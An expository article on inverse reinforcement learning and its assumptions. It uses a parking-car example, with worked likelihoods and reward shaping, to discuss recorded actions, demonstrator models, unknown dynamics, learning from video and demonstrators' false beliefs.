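# Limits of inverse reinforcement learning from human demonstrations: recorded actions, imperfect demonstrators and changed environments

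## What inverse reinforcement learning is and what it assumes about demonstrations

Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) is a family of machine-learning methods for inferring what an agent wants from what it does. Ordinary reinforcement learning starts with a reward function, which scores how good each state and action is for the agent, and searches for behaviour that collects as much reward as possible. IRL starts with the behaviour and searches for a reward function that would explain it. Russell (1998) posed the problem in *Learning Agents for Uncertain Environments (Extended Abstract)*. Engineers have since used IRL to teach a remote-controlled helicopter advanced manoeuvres and to predict taxi drivers' routes (Arora and Doshi, 2018, *A Survey of Inverse Reinforcement Learning*).

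Inferring a reward from behaviour requires assumptions. Standard methods assume that someone has recorded the demonstrator's actions, and that the learner knows both how the demonstrator's wants lead to actions and how the environment responds. These assumptions often don't hold for people or the records of their behaviour.

### States, actions and rewards: parking a car

Suppose a driver wants to park. The car can be in three states: in the street, beside a free space, or parked. The driver has two actions, drive and wait. Driving moves the car from the street to beside the space, from there into the space, and from the space back out to the street. Waiting leaves the car where it is. These rules are the dynamics, and in general they are probabilities. On an icy road, for example, driving might get the car into the space only four times in five. The states, actions and dynamics make up the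 environment. Adding a reward function and a discount factor gives a Markov decision process, called "Markov" because the next state depends only on the current state and action.

Suppose the driver gets a reward of 1 for every time step in the parked state and 0 otherwise. The discount factor, γ, makes later rewards count for less. At γ = 0.9, a reward counts for 0.9 of its size one step away and 0.81 two steps away. A policy is a rule that gives the probability of each action in each state, and the value of a state under a policy is the discounted reward the agent can expect from that state on. The driver's best policy is to drive until parked and then wait. Under this policy, the parked state has a value of 1 + 0.9 + 0.81 + … = 10, the spot beside the space 9, and the street 8.1.

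Q(s, a) is the value of taking action a in state s and acting as well as possible afterwards. Beside the space, driving has a Q of 9 and waiting has a Q of 8.1, because waiting only delays the same reward by one step. An optimal policy picks an action with the highest Q in every state.

In an inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) problem, the reward function is unknown. The learner gets the environment and either the demonstrator's full policy or a set of action traces (records of successive states with the action taken in each), and it must find a reward function that best explains them. Behavioural cloning instead treats the traces as labelled examples and fits a direct mapping from states to actions, without inferring a reward. Parr (2024), in the lecture slides *Learning From Observing Behavior*, lists simplicity as its advantage and fragility as its drawback, since the clone has training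 data only for states that the demonstrator visited, a problem that gets worse when the environment changes.

Apprenticeship learning sits between imitating an expert and learning what the expert prefers. It aims for a policy that does as well as the expert's by the expert's own reward, and it may use an inferred reward to get there. Some authors use the term more loosely, for any learning from an expert. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, point out that someone who uses IRL to imitate can accept a false reward if it helps the imitation, but someone who uses it to learn a person's preferences cannot.

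### How the main methods use the data

Ng and Russell (2000), in *Algorithms for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, assumed that the demonstrator acts optimally and asked which rewards fit that assumption. Number the actions so that the expert's choice in every state is action 1, let P₁ be the matrix of next-state probabilities under that choice and Pₐ the matrix under some other action, and list the rewards of the states in a vector R. The expert's policy is optimal exactly when, for every other action a,

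(P₁ − Pₐ)(I − γP₁)⁻¹R ≥ 0

in every entry. The product (I − γP₁)⁻¹R is the list of state values under the expert's policy, so the condition requires each of the expert's actions to lead, on average, to a next state at least as valuable as any alternative would. For the parking driver, with rewards x for the street, y for the spot beside the space and z for being parked, the condition boils down to y ≤ z and x ≤ 0.1y + 0.9z. Plenty of triples pass. To choose among them Ng and Russell added rules of thumb, which The Gradient's *Learning from humans* (2018) explains: prefer the reward that opens the widest gap between the expert's action and the next best one, and prefer small rewards confined to few states. Both fit into a linear program, which a computer can solve efficiently.

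Abbeel and Ng (2004), in *Apprenticeship Learning via Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, aimed to match the expert's performance rather than recover the true reward. They assumed that the reward is a weighted sum of known features of the state, such as a car's lane or whether it has just hit something. The value of a policy is then the same weighted sum of its feature expectations, which are the expected discounted totals of each feature under that policy. Two policies with nearly equal feature expectations therefore have nearly equal value, whatever the weights are. Their algorithm keeps a list of policies. In each round it finds the weights under which the expert outperforms every policy on the list by the widest margin, computes the best policy for those weights and adds it to the list. It stops once the margin falls below a chosen tolerance, and a mixture of the listed policies then performs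 within that tolerance of the expert. The number of demonstrations sufficient for this grows only slightly faster than the number of features. Abbeel and Ng state that the weights the algorithm finds need not be the expert's own.

Matching features does not determine a single policy, because many policies, and many mixtures of policies, produce the same feature totals. *Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Ziebart, Maas and colleagues, 2008) resolves this ambiguity by choosing, among all probability distributions over whole paths that match the observed feature counts, the one with the highest entropy, which adds no further assumptions. When each action has only one possible outcome, the probability of a path is proportional to the exponential of its total reward, so paths with equal reward are equally likely and better paths are exponentially more likely. The method adjusts the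 reward weights until the feature counts expected under the model equal the counts in the data. When outcomes are uncertain, it also multiplies by the transition probabilities, an approximation that holds if chance has little effect on how people behave.

Their test used over 100,000 miles of GPS traces from 25 taxi drivers in Pittsburgh and a road network of more than 300,000 segments. The model was given the start and end of trips it had not trained on, and its most likely route shared 78.8% of the distance with the route the driver took. Predicting the fastest route gave 72.4%. This is a modest improvement in predicting drivers' routes, but it doesn't directly check the inferred preferences, because nobody knows the drivers' true reward function.

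### The Bayesian likelihood and what goes into it

Ramachandran and Amir (2007), in *Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, treated each recorded action as evidence. The learner starts with a prior probability for every candidate reward function R and updates it by how well R predicts what the demonstrator did. For a record of states s₁, …, sₖ and actions a₁, …, aₖ, the likelihood is a product with one factor per action:

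P(record | R) = P(a₁ | s₁, R) × P(a₂ | s₂, R) × … × P(aₖ | sₖ, R)

with each factor given by

P(a | s, R) = exp(β · Q(s, a)) / Z(s)

Here Q is computed for the candidate reward R, and Z(s) scales the probabilities of the available actions so that they add up to one. The number β (beta; Ramachandran and Amir write alpha) measures how reliably the demonstrator picks the better action. A demonstrator who follows this rule is called Boltzmann-rational. The factors can be multiplied because Ramachandran and Amir also assume a stationary policy, one that does not change with time or earlier events. A demonstrator who is still learning the task would violate this assumption.

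In the parking example with β = 1, the reward of 1 for being parked gives the actions in the record "drive, drive, wait" probabilities of about 0.69, 0.71 and 0.85, and their product is about 0.42. A reward of zero everywhere makes both actions equally likely at each step, so the record has probability 0.125. The record is therefore a little more than three times as likely under the parking reward, and repeated demonstrations would increase that ratio.

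Three inputs go into this calculation, and if any of them is missing the likelihood has no value:

- the recorded actions, since each factor is the probability of a particular action;
- a demonstrator model, the learner's assumption about how a reward function produces behaviour, which here is the exponential rule with its β;
- the dynamics, because Q looks ahead to the states that an action leads to.

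The other methods use much the same inputs but rely on them to different degrees. Ng and Russell assume that the demonstrator acts optimally. Ramachandran and Amir proved that, when the expert's policy is optimal and fully known, Ng and Russell's algorithm is a special case of their own Bayesian method, returning the single most probable reward under a prior that expects most rewards to be near zero. In their experiments with somewhat suboptimal demonstrators, the Bayesian method came closer to the true reward than Ng and Russell's algorithm did. The demonstrators were computer programs, one that had not finished learning and one that planned only a limited number of steps ahead, so the result applies to people only to the extent that they err in similar ways.

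The choice of demonstrator model can matter even when two models look alike. Ziebart and colleagues describe three equally good routes from A to B, two of which share their first turn. Their model gives each route a probability of one third. The action-by-action model splits the probability equally at the first junction, so the separate route gets one half and the other two get a quarter each. Because the models assign different probabilities to the same routes, fitting them to the same trips can yield different inferred preferences.

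### Why a perfect expert still leaves many rewards possible

Even if the expert is optimal and the learner sees the full policy and knows the dynamics exactly, the learner still cannot uniquely determine the reward.

Under strict optimality, the simplest reward that fits any demonstrations is zero everywhere, because it makes every policy optimal, including the expert's. Ng and Russell needed their rules of thumb for this reason. The Boltzmann model avoids the problem, as the numbers above show, because it expects an indifferent driver to act at random.

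Multiplying every reward by the same positive number also leaves the best action unchanged, because it multiplies every Q by that number. Adding a constant to every reward doesn't change behavior either. In the Boltzmann model, scaling up the rewards makes choices more reliable, but so does increasing β, so a learner that knows neither the scale nor β cannot separate them.

Potential shaping is less obvious and does more damage. Pick any function Φ (phi) that assigns a number, a "potential", to each state, and define a new reward

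r′(s, a) = r(s, a) + γ · E[Φ(s′)] − Φ(s)

where s′ is the next state and E[Φ(s′)] is its expected potential after action a in state s. The agent now earns a bonus for moving to states of high potential and pays it back on leaving them. Add up the discounted bonuses along any path and they cancel in pairs, until all that remains is −Φ of the starting state. So Q′(s, a) = Q(s, a) − Φ(s). Every action in a given state loses the same amount, and their order stays as it was.

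In the earlier example of the parking driver, the potentials are 0 for the street, 5 for the spot beside the space and 10 for being parked.

| State | Action | Original reward | Q | Shaped reward | Q after shaping |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Street | Drive | 0 | 8.1 | 4.5 | 8.1 |
| Street | Wait | 0 | 7.29 | 0 | 7.29 |
| Beside the space | Drive | 0 | 9 | 4 | 4 |
| Beside the space | Wait | 0 | 8.1 | −0.5 | 3.1 |
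| Parked | Drive | 1 | 8.29 | −9 | −1.71 |
| Parked | Wait | 1 | 10 | 0 | 0 |

The original reward describes a driver who likes being parked, while the shaped reward describes one who enjoys driving towards a space, hates pulling out of one and gets nothing from staying parked. The two drivers behave identically. If they are Boltzmann-rational, they also make the same mistakes at the same rates, because the difference in value between the two actions in each state is unchanged. The likelihood is therefore 0.42 for both, and no amount of data from this street can distinguish them. A learner can rule out the second driver by assumption, for instance by allowing rewards only on states, as Ramachandran and Amir do, but that assumption does not come from the data. The shaping formula includes the expected potential of the next state, which depends on the dynamics, so the two rewards can lead to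 different behaviour if the dynamics change.

Some recent theory stops trying to pick a winner and studies the whole collection. The feasible reward set contains all reward functions consistent with the observed behaviour under a given demonstrator model. For an optimal expert, these are the rewards under which no action anywhere beats the expert's. Metelli, Lazzati and Restelli (2023), in *Towards Theoretical Understanding of Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, work with an explicit description of it, for tasks with a fixed number of steps. In the discounted notation used here, a reward is feasible exactly when it has the form

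r(s, a) = V(s) − γ · E[V(s′)] − A(s, a)

where V is any function of the state, and A is zero for actions that the expert takes and any non-negative number for actions that the expert never takes. The part with V is potential shaping, with −V as the potential. The part with A is a free choice of how much worse the rejected actions are. Setting V to zero gives an instructive member of the set: a reward of nothing for whatever the expert did and a penalty for everything else. This "explains" any behaviour whatever, and it is useless for predicting what the expert would want in a situation that the demonstrations never covered.

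More data makes the estimate of the feasible set more precise but doesn't shrink the true set. Metelli and colleagues proved how fast the estimate can improve when the learner can query the environment and the expert in any state. They also proved that a small error in the estimated dynamics causes only a small error in the estimated set, provided the expert's choices are right and the learner allows every bounded reward. This guarantee fails under some common restrictions on the reward. For example, if rewards can depend only on the state, two almost identical sets of dynamics can produce very different feasible sets. Restricting the rewards therefore reduces the ambiguity but can make the estimate much more sensitive to errors about the environment.

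### Why it attracted interest as a way to learn human values

Russell later proposed IRL as a way for AI systems to learn human values. In a post for the AI Alignment Forum's sequence on value learning, Steinhardt and Evans describe the aim as building systems that would eventually be far more powerful than any human and would act on the values they had inferred. IRL is appealing partly because reward functions are hard to write by hand. Abbeel and Ng were competent drivers but did not believe they could specify one for driving well. IRL could also draw on more data. Supervised learning needs examples that people label for the purpose, whereas IRL could potentially use any record of human behaviour. Steinhardt and Evans mention logs of user activity, online videos, history books and literature.

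A reward may also transfer better to a new environment than a policy does. Arora and Doshi argue that even a slight change in the environment can make a copied policy unusable, while the reward still specifies the goal. Course slides from the University of Toronto give an example with parking lots. The learner observes someone driving through one lot, infers how the driver trades off smoothness, curvature, distance to obstacles and alignment with the lot's main directions, and applies those weights to the map of another lot.

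A good imitation is not enough for this purpose, because a wrong reward can still predict the recorded behaviour well. Human values are never directly observed, so there is no test set for checking the inferred reward. Its accuracy therefore depends entirely on the assumptions that link behaviour to reward.

### The three requirements, in strong and weak form

In the strong reading of the assumption that actions are recorded, the data are error-free pairs of state and action, one for each step, and the actions come from a list the learner knows. Arora and Doshi's definition of IRL uses this reading, with all trajectories "perfectly observed". In the weak reading, the record need only let the learner work out the actions or their probabilities, or do without them. A sequence of states can be enough. In the parking example, only driving takes the car from the street to the space, so the positions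 show which action was taken. Abbeel and Ng's algorithm needs only state sequences when its features depend only on states. The proposal *IRL in General Environments* notes that typical IRL algorithms often leave open how to get from raw observations to a record of actions.

Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) assumes that the learner has a correct model of the demonstrator. The strong form of this assumption is that the demonstrator is optimal, or optimal apart from random error of a simple, known kind. The weaker form allows any kind of irrationality, provided that the learner knows the planner (the function that turns a reward into a policy, errors included) well enough to work back from the policy to the reward. According to Skalse and Abate, most IRL algorithms use some form of noisy optimality, but the real relation between preferences and behaviour is far too complex for any simple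 model to capture fully. The model must also cover what the demonstrator knew. Russell's original statement of the problem, quoted by Ramachandran and Amir, included measurements of the agent's sensory inputs as well as its behaviour. The standard formulation omits the sensory inputs because it assumes that the demonstrator sees the true state.

**A known and matching environment.** The learner needs to know the dynamics under which the demonstrator acted to infer the reward, and it needs the new environment to resemble the old one to use that reward. It can meet either requirement without the other. The strong version of this assumption is that the learner knows the transition probabilities exactly and will apply the reward under those same probabilities. The weak version is that the learner can estimate the dynamics from samples, and the new environment may differ as long as all the rewards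 that the data could not distinguish still recommend acceptable behaviour there. Steinhardt and Evans find the assumptions of recorded actions and known dynamics reasonable for an expert parking a car, where instruments can log the steering and a simulator can supply the dynamics. They say both assumptions fail for videos and history books.

The weaker versions of these assumptions are easier to satisfy separately than together. To reconstruct the driver's actions from the car's positions, a learner needs to know the dynamics. If it must estimate the dynamics from those same positions, it cannot tell whether the driver chose to wait or the engine stalled.

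## Why the demonstrator's actions must be recorded

The Bayesian likelihood has one factor for each recorded action. When the record holds only states, such as a car's successive positions, the learner has no action to put into that factor. It has to use the probability of the observed step instead, which means adding up every action that could have produced it:

P(s′ | s, R) = Σₐ P(s′ | s, a) × P(a | s, R)

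The sum runs over all actions available in state s. The first term comes from the dynamics and the second from the demonstrator model. Depending on the dynamics, a learner without recorded actions may need a few times more data, or it may be unable to tell two rewards apart however much data it has.

### Equal outcomes and slippery roads

Suppose the driver from the parking example can pull into the space gently or hard, and both ways park the car in one time step. Reward A subtracts 1 for hard driving because the driver dislikes jolts. Reward B subtracts 1 for gentle driving because the driver finds it tedious. With β = 1, a recorded gentle action is about 2.7 times as probable under A as under B, so ten of them favour A by a factor of about 22,000. If only positions are recorded, the probability of driving gently is added to the probability of driving hard, and the total is the same under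 both rewards, so even a million recorded parkings would not distinguish A from B.

An incomplete list of possible actions can also lead the learner to infer the wrong preferences. Suppose a driver is indifferent between driving gently, driving hard and waiting, and so chooses each equally often. The driver will move two-thirds of the time. If the learner's list includes only one way to drive, it will predict that an indifferent driver moves half the time, and it will wrongly infer from the extra movement that this driver prefers moving to waiting.

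Now put the driver on an icy road with two actions, aiming straight ahead and aiming sideways. Either one sends the car where the driver aimed with probability 0.8 and the other way with probability 0.2. If the car moves sideways, Bayes' rule gives the probability of each action behind the move:

P(a | s, s′) = P(s′ | s, a) × P(a | s) / P(s′ | s)

If a driver is equally likely to aim straight or sideways, and the car moves sideways in 20% of attempts to go straight and 80% of attempts to go sideways, then by Bayes' rule the chance that a sideways move was an attempt to go straight is (0.2 × 0.5) / (0.2 × 0.5 + 0.8 × 0.5), or 20%. *Imitation Learning from Observations by Minimizing Inverse Dynamics Disagreement* (Yang, Ma and colleagues, 2019) uses this formula to define an inverse dynamics model, which infers an action from its outcome.

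That figure depends on the driver's habits. For a driver who aims straight nine times in ten, there is a 69% probability that the same sideways move was an attempt to go straight. So the learner cannot first work out the actions and then infer the reward, because working out the actions requires some idea of what the driver wants. The learner can avoid this problem by summing over the possible actions separately for each candidate reward.

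Ice weakens the evidence but doesn't destroy it. Suppose the driver would aim sideways 90% of the time under one reward and 10% of the time under another. A recorded sideways action is 9 times as likely under the first reward as under the second, while a recorded sideways movement is only 2.8 times as likely. On average, a learner that sees only movements needs about three and a half times as many steps to become as confident as one that sees actions. This assumes the learner knows how slippery the road is. Otherwise, it can't use movements to distinguish a driver who aims sideways 10% of the time on this ice from one who aims sideways 26% of the time on a dry road, because both move sideways 26% of the time.

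### Two pilots and a reflexive blow

In 2017 Steinhardt and Evans argued that IRL is much harder when the system learns from video. They imagine footage of two co-pilots flying a plane. Each frame shows only part of what is happening, the footage often jumps forward in time, and the pilots' actions can be as slight as a nudge of the controls or a nod. Then someone attacks one of the pilots, who hits back by reflex. An IRL system has to determine whether the blow is evidence of his values. Steinhardt and Evans argue that a system relying on an off-the-shelf action classifier will lock in contentious assumptions about the mental processes behind the blow. It cannot learn better assumptions from the data, because nobody observes those processes directly.

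How much the blow should affect the inference depends on whether the pilot chose to hit. Suppose hitting back is worth 2 more than holding back under one reward, and 2 less under another. If he chose to hit (with β = 1), the blow favours the first reward by a factor of 7.4. If it was a pure reflex, he would have hit back whatever he valued, so the factor is 1. If such blows are reflexes half the time, the factor is 1.7. We can't tell from footage of a single blow which factor to use.

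Still, the claim is too strong if it covers every action classifier. A sensor can check whether a label like "right arm extended" or "W key pressed" is correct, and such a label implies nothing about motive. The assumption about motive enters a step later, when the learner gives the movement a Boltzmann factor and so treats it as a choice. One could change that step and keep the classifier, for example by giving reflexes a separate term in the likelihood. A label like "retaliates", however, already contains a judgement about why the person moved. Steinhardt and Evans are right that the video does not determine which movements count as choices, and that some part of the system must.

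Someone also has to list the possible actions. A computer game already defines them, but in a cockpit someone must decide whether a nod counts as one. That decision can change the inferred reward, as in the case of the indifferent driver.

### Partial views and missing steps

Hidden steps are easier to handle than reflexes because a learner can treat them as missing data. *A Hierarchical Bayesian model for Inverse RL in Partially-Controlled Environments* (2021) explains that if the learner ignores them, the demonstrator's observed feature totals leave out whatever happens in the hidden states. A worker who always inspects the goods behind a pillar would then seem never to inspect them. One remedy is expectation-maximization, in which the learner guesses the reward, works out what probably happened in the gaps under that guess, refits the reward, and repeats.

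Suresh and Doshi (2021), in *Marginal MAP Estimation for Inverse RL under Occlusion with Observer Noise*, found that approach slow and apt to settle on a poor solution. They extended the sum over actions to everything that the camera missed or misread:

P(observations | R) = Σ P(observations | path) × P(path | R)

The number of possible paths, meaning full sequences of states and actions, grows exponentially with the number of steps. The parking example has three states and two actions, so there are six combinations per step and about 60 million paths over ten steps. Suresh and Doshi narrow down the possible contents of each gap by searching forwards and backwards. They tested the method on a toy problem, in which a drone watches a fugitive on a 4 × 4 grid, and on a robot arm that learned to sort onions on a conveyor by watching a person. They report more accurate rewards and shorter run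 times than with expectation-maximization.

Their method requires the learner to know the dynamics, the error rates of its own perception, and which steps are missing. This information can be available in a factory, but an edited film usually doesn't even show how much time has passed between two shots.

Scientists who study human movement have a similar problem, since they can film a hand but not the motor commands behind it. Straub and Koeppl (2023), in *Probabilistic inverse optimal control for non-linear partially observable systems*, derived an approximate likelihood for data in which the action signals are unobserved. ("Inverse optimal control" is the control-engineering name for much the same problem as IRL, with costs in place of rewards.) They tested the method on two simulated control tasks and two human tasks, and could separate the costs of a movement from the person's uncertainty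 about what they perceive. *Inverse Optimal Control Adapted to the Noise Characteristics* (2021) notes that sensorimotor researchers often have quite accurate models of both the task dynamics and their subjects' noise. Such models help a great deal in the laboratory, but nobody has them for a scene in a film.

### Guessing the actions and then using them as data

Much of the work on learning from observation estimates the missing actions with an inverse dynamics model and then treats the estimates as if they were recorded actions.

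Torabi, Warnell and Stone (2018), in *Behavioral Cloning from Observation*, inferred an expert's unrecorded actions in three steps. The learner first acts at random and records each action with the states before and after it. It fits an inverse dynamics model to these records. Then it uses the model to label each of the expert's transitions with the most probable action, and trains a policy on the labelled data. They tested the method on four simulated tasks, including balancing a pole, which took 1,000 random steps, and making a four-legged "ant" run, which took 500,000. They compared it with methods that had the expert's actions, including generative adversarial imitation learning (GAIL), which trains a policy until a classifier can no longer tell its state-action pairs from the expert's. GAIL needed at least 40 times as many interactions with the environment to perform equally well. Behavioural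 cloning from observation nearly matched GAIL's final score on the ant task but did worse than the methods with actions on the MountainCar task. The experts were trained programs with the same simulated bodies as the learner, so the test was a good deal easier than learning from people.

Choosing only the most probable action discards the uncertainty that the sum preserved. On the icy road, a model fitted to random driving labels every sideways movement "aimed sideways". If the driver always aims straight, all these labels are wrong, and the driver appears to choose the sideways action one time in five. More demonstrations only make the learner more confident in this error. Torabi and colleagues also tried a version in which the learner tests its new policy and refits the model on the results. *Imitating Unknown Policies via Exploration* (2020) found that this refitting tends to make the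 model worse when the new data contain misleading actions, as they often do in early rounds. It proposed mixing in some of the original random experience.

Baker, Akkaya and colleagues at OpenAI applied the same idea to the video game Minecraft in *Video PreTraining (VPT)* (2022). They paid contractors to play while software logged their keypresses and mouse movements. They used 1,962 hours of this play to train an inverse dynamics model, which inferred each action from the frames before and after it. On contractor play it had not seen, the model predicted 90.6% of keypresses correctly and explained 97% of the variance in mouse movement. The team then collected about 270,000 hours of online video, kept about 70,000 hours of clean footage, used the model to label the actions in it and trained a policy to imitate them. In a smaller test, about 100 hours of logged play gave nearly all the benefit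 of the full set.

So few hours are enough because working out which key someone pressed is far easier than predicting what they will do next. The inverse dynamics model needed about a hundredth of the data that a behavioural cloning model did. This answers part of Steinhardt and Evans's worry, because a learner with a small amount of logged behaviour can recover actions from a huge amount of ordinary video. Minecraft is a favourable case, though, because the contractors and the players in the selected videos use the same kind of controls under the same game rules. The 90.6% figure also comes from contractors' play, because nobody has the true keypresses for the online videos.

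VPT also does not infer what players want. The imitation policy made 0.19 crafting tables per hour of play, against 5.44 for the contractors. A version trained further, with a reward that the researchers wrote by hand, item by item, made a diamond pickaxe in 2.5% of ten-minute games, compared with 12% for people. An IRL system could use the guessed keypresses as its action record, but it would have to allow for errors in roughly one keypress in ten. Random errors would mostly make the player look less reliable, but if the model tended to miss one key, the player would seem to dislike what that key does.

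### Latent actions

Latent action models are designed to train mostly on video without action labels. One network compresses the difference between two successive frames into a short code, and another predicts the later frame from the earlier frame and the code. Because the code is short, it can hold only the main changes, which researchers hope the agent caused. *Imitating Latent Policies from Observation* (2018) introduced an early version that learned a policy over such codes, then matched the codes to real actions through a limited number of interactions with the environment. In the now-standard pipeline, a policy learns to predict the codes, and a decoder trained on a small set of labelled trajectories converts the codes into actions.

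Recordings often show movement other than the agent's. In *Latent Action Learning Requires Supervision in the Presence of Distractors*, Nikulin, Zisman and colleagues (2025) tested the approach on simulated control tasks with visual distractions and found that the leading method, LAPO, struggled. Changes to the method made its latent action codes eight times better, measured by how well a linear model could predict the true actions from them. Adding true action labels for 2.5% of the data while the codes were still being learned then improved performance on the final tasks by a factor of 4.2 on average. Researchers usually add labels only afterwards, for the decoder.

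*Segment to Focus* (2026) states the goal more formally. It divides the scene into a part that the agent controls and a part that changes on its own, and requires the code to describe only the controlled part. It tries to do this without labels in the first stage, though the pipeline's decoder still needs some.

The large benefit from a few labels is not surprising. Suppose a pedestrian steps off the kerb whenever a driver brakes. A code that tracks the pedestrian may predict the next frame as well as one that tracks the brake. The frames alone don't show which of the two the driver controls, but a few minutes of brake-pedal data would. An IRL method that used the pedestrian code by mistake would infer the driver's values from the pedestrian's movements.

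### Rewards on states, and demonstrators with other bodies

A learner can do without recorded actions if it assumes that the demonstrator's reward depends only on states. *Maximum-Likelihood Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Finite-Time Guarantees* (2022) proves that its fitting problem can then be rewritten for records of visited states alone, and its algorithm still runs. It also argues that such a reward is more likely to be useful for predicting behaviour under different dynamics.

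A reward that depends only on states cannot represent effort. It scores gentle and hard driving equally, so optimising it favours neither. Worse, the learned reward for a place can include the effort of reaching it. Suppose a walker would get 3 units of pleasure from the view at the top of a hill but 4 units of displeasure from the climb, and so stays at the bottom. A learner that allows only rewards on states concludes that the top is no better than the bottom. If someone then builds a cable car, the walker will take it, contrary to the learner's prediction.

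Even when actions are recorded, differences between the demonstrator's body and the learner's push researchers towards rewards on states. A human arm and a robot arm have no common list of actions, so even a perfect record of a person's muscle signals would not show which motor commands the robot should send. But both can take the task through similar stages. Torabi and colleagues describe a 2017 method by Liu and others that rewards the learner at each time step for being close to the demonstrator in a space of learned image features. The method assumes that both work at exactly the same pace. Third-person imitation learning, which Stadie, Abbeel and Sutskever proposed the same year, trains the learner to match the expert on image features that do not reveal whose camera view they came from. XIRL (2021), short for cross-embodiment inverse reinforcement learning, uses videos of differently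 shaped demonstrators to learn how far along the task each frame is, then rewards progress towards the finished state.

Another option is to translate the person's movements into the robot's own commands. *Feasibility-aware Imitation Learning from Observation with Multimodal Feedback* (2026) does this by building on behavioural cloning from observation. It uses an inverse dynamics model of the robot to estimate which action would take the robot from each demonstrated state to the next. These estimated actions are useful for control, but they don't record what the person did or how much effort it took.

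The choice between matching an object's path and rewarding its final position matters when the demonstrator's body shaped the behaviour. For example, someone with a bad back may slide a heavy box across the floor instead of lifting it. A robot that matches the box's path will slide it too, and may scratch the floor unnecessarily. A robot rewarded for the box's final position will lift it. Lifting is right in this case, but it would be wrong if the person had slid the box because its contents were fragile.

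### When states reveal the actions

Yang and colleagues worked out exactly what imitation loses without actions. They compare two ways of measuring how far a learner's behaviour is from the expert's. One compares state-action pairs, as GAIL does. The other compares pairs of successive states, as its action-free variant GAIfO does. If learner and expert share the same dynamics, then

D(state-action pairs) = D(pairs of states) + D(actions, given the pair of states)

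where D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of the difference between two probability distributions. The last term is what a state-only method cannot see. It is zero if only one action can produce each transition. In a grid world where the agent could reach the next square by walking, jumping or other means, GAIL and GAIfO scored the same when there was one way to move, and GAIfO fell further behind as the researchers added more. Yang and colleagues' own method recovers part of the loss by favouring policies with varied actions. That helps with imitation, but it adds no information about which actions the expert preferred.

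How many real systems have one action per transition? Cheng, Liu and colleagues (2020), in *On the Guaranteed Almost Equivalence between Imitation Learning from Observation and Demonstration*, argue that ordinary robots very nearly do. The positions and velocities of a robot's joints before and after a short time step determine its acceleration, and the equations of motion then determine the forces that its motors must have applied. The argument also survives a small amount of randomness. In their experiments the version without actions did as well as the version with them, contrary to what Yang and colleagues had found on similar tasks:

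| Experiment | Task | Expert's score | With actions (GAIL) | States only (GAIfO) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yang and colleagues | Hopper | 3,646 | 3,250 | 1,021 |
| Cheng and colleagues | Hopper | 3,492 | 3,230 | 3,252 |
| Yang and colleagues | HalfCheetah | 5,989 | 6,279 | 3,955 |
| Cheng and colleagues | HalfCheetah | 4,993 | 3,270 | 3,382 |

Cheng and colleagues suspect that earlier gaps came from unstable training and implementation details, such as whether the networks' inputs were normalised. That is plausible for Hopper. On HalfCheetah, both of their versions fell far short of the expert, so the tie is weaker evidence that nothing was missing. Their theorem also requires the full state, including velocities, and the same dynamics for learner and expert. Even then, it doesn't cover machines like the robotic hands that Yang and colleagues describe, in which countless combinations of joint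 forces produce the same change of pose. The same is true of people, who can tense opposing muscles in an arm and tire themselves out without moving it.

Economists have gone further and asked what a researcher can recover when both the actions and their effects are unknown. Hu and Xin (2019), in *Identification and Estimation of Dynamic Structural Models with Unobserved Choices*, rely on choices that change over time while the effects of those choices stay the same. Take a fixed current state and two possible actions, which lead on average to next states m₁ and m₀. If the agent picks the first action with probability p in some period, the average next state in that period is

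μ = p·m₁ + (1 − p)·m₀, so p = (μ − m₀) / (m₁ − m₀)

Two periods give two such equations with four unknowns: m₁, m₀ and a value of p for each period. Hu and Xin get two more equations by comparing the spread and skew of the next state between the two periods. This works if the random part of each transition is independent of the action and has the same distribution in both periods.

They applied the method to US governors from 1950 to 2000, treating effort as the hidden action and spending per person as the state. They estimated that the probability of shirking was 31% higher in the last period of a term than in the first year. The estimate depends on effort having the same effect on spending throughout the term. If legislatures behave differently just before an election, the method could wrongly attribute the resulting change in spending to the governor's effort.

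A learner can recover actions from states if only one action could have produced each transition and the learner knows the dynamics or can collect some labelled examples. When transitions are noisy, it can still recover how often the demonstrator chose each action if it knows the noise or has the kind of variation over time that Hu and Xin use. Their formula divides by m₁ − m₀, so it fails when two actions lead to the same place, which makes this difference zero. No amount of footage of the car's position will then show whether the driver prefers to drive gently or hard, so the learner needs a sensor on the pedal.

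## What the demonstrator believed, could do and meant to show

A sensor on the pedal would show exactly how the driver used it, but not what she knew or what else she could have done. She may have believed something false, had fewer options than the learner assumes, or driven that way to teach a passenger. In each case, she chose a good action given her beliefs, her options and all her goals. The learner has the wrong model of her, so it infers the wrong preference from a sensible action.

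### False beliefs

Steinhardt and Evans give the example of someone who travels to a cafe that has already closed. A learner that assumes she knew it was closed will infer that she wanted something else, such as a walk.

Suppose a coffee is worth 4 to her, the trip costs her 1, and staying at home is worth 0. If she thinks there is a 90% chance the cafe is open, the trip is worth 0.9 × 4 − 1 = 2.6. With β = 1, she goes with probability 0.93. A learner that assumes she knows the cafe is closed values the trip at −1 and predicts that she goes with probability 0.27. This prediction is the same whether coffee is worth 4 to her or nothing, so the learner can't infer anything from the trip about how much she values coffee. It can only explain the trip by inferring that she likes walking or acts at random.

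The learner can fix this by computing the value of each action from the person's beliefs instead of the true state. But her choice depends only on the probability she assigns to the cafe being open multiplied by how much she values the coffee, so the choice alone doesn't reveal either one. Someone who is 90% sure the cafe is open and values coffee at 4 acts just like someone who is 45% sure and values it at 8.

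Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman (2015), in *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents*, inferred beliefs and preferences together. Their program assigns a probability to each combination of beliefs, preferences, noise level and tendency to give in to temptation, according to how well that combination predicts the recorded actions. In one test, a figure on a street map takes a long route past a closed noodle shop and eats at a vegetarian cafe. If the figure thought the shop was open, the best explanation for the route is that it loves noodles, but if it knew the shop was closed, the route isn't evidence of whether it likes them. The program gives some probability to both explanations.

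They then asked people to explain such routes in their own words. Forty people saw the noodle shop route and 31 saw a walk to the farther of two donut shops. Many explanations involved false beliefs ("when he got there, it was closed"), and for each route the three most plausible kinds of explanation were the same for the people and the program. Two further experiments, with 120 and 50 people, were mainly about temptation. The results show that the program's inferences are much like those of onlookers, but not that onlookers are right, since a figure on a map has no real preferences to check against. Evans and colleagues call for better standards than human judgement.

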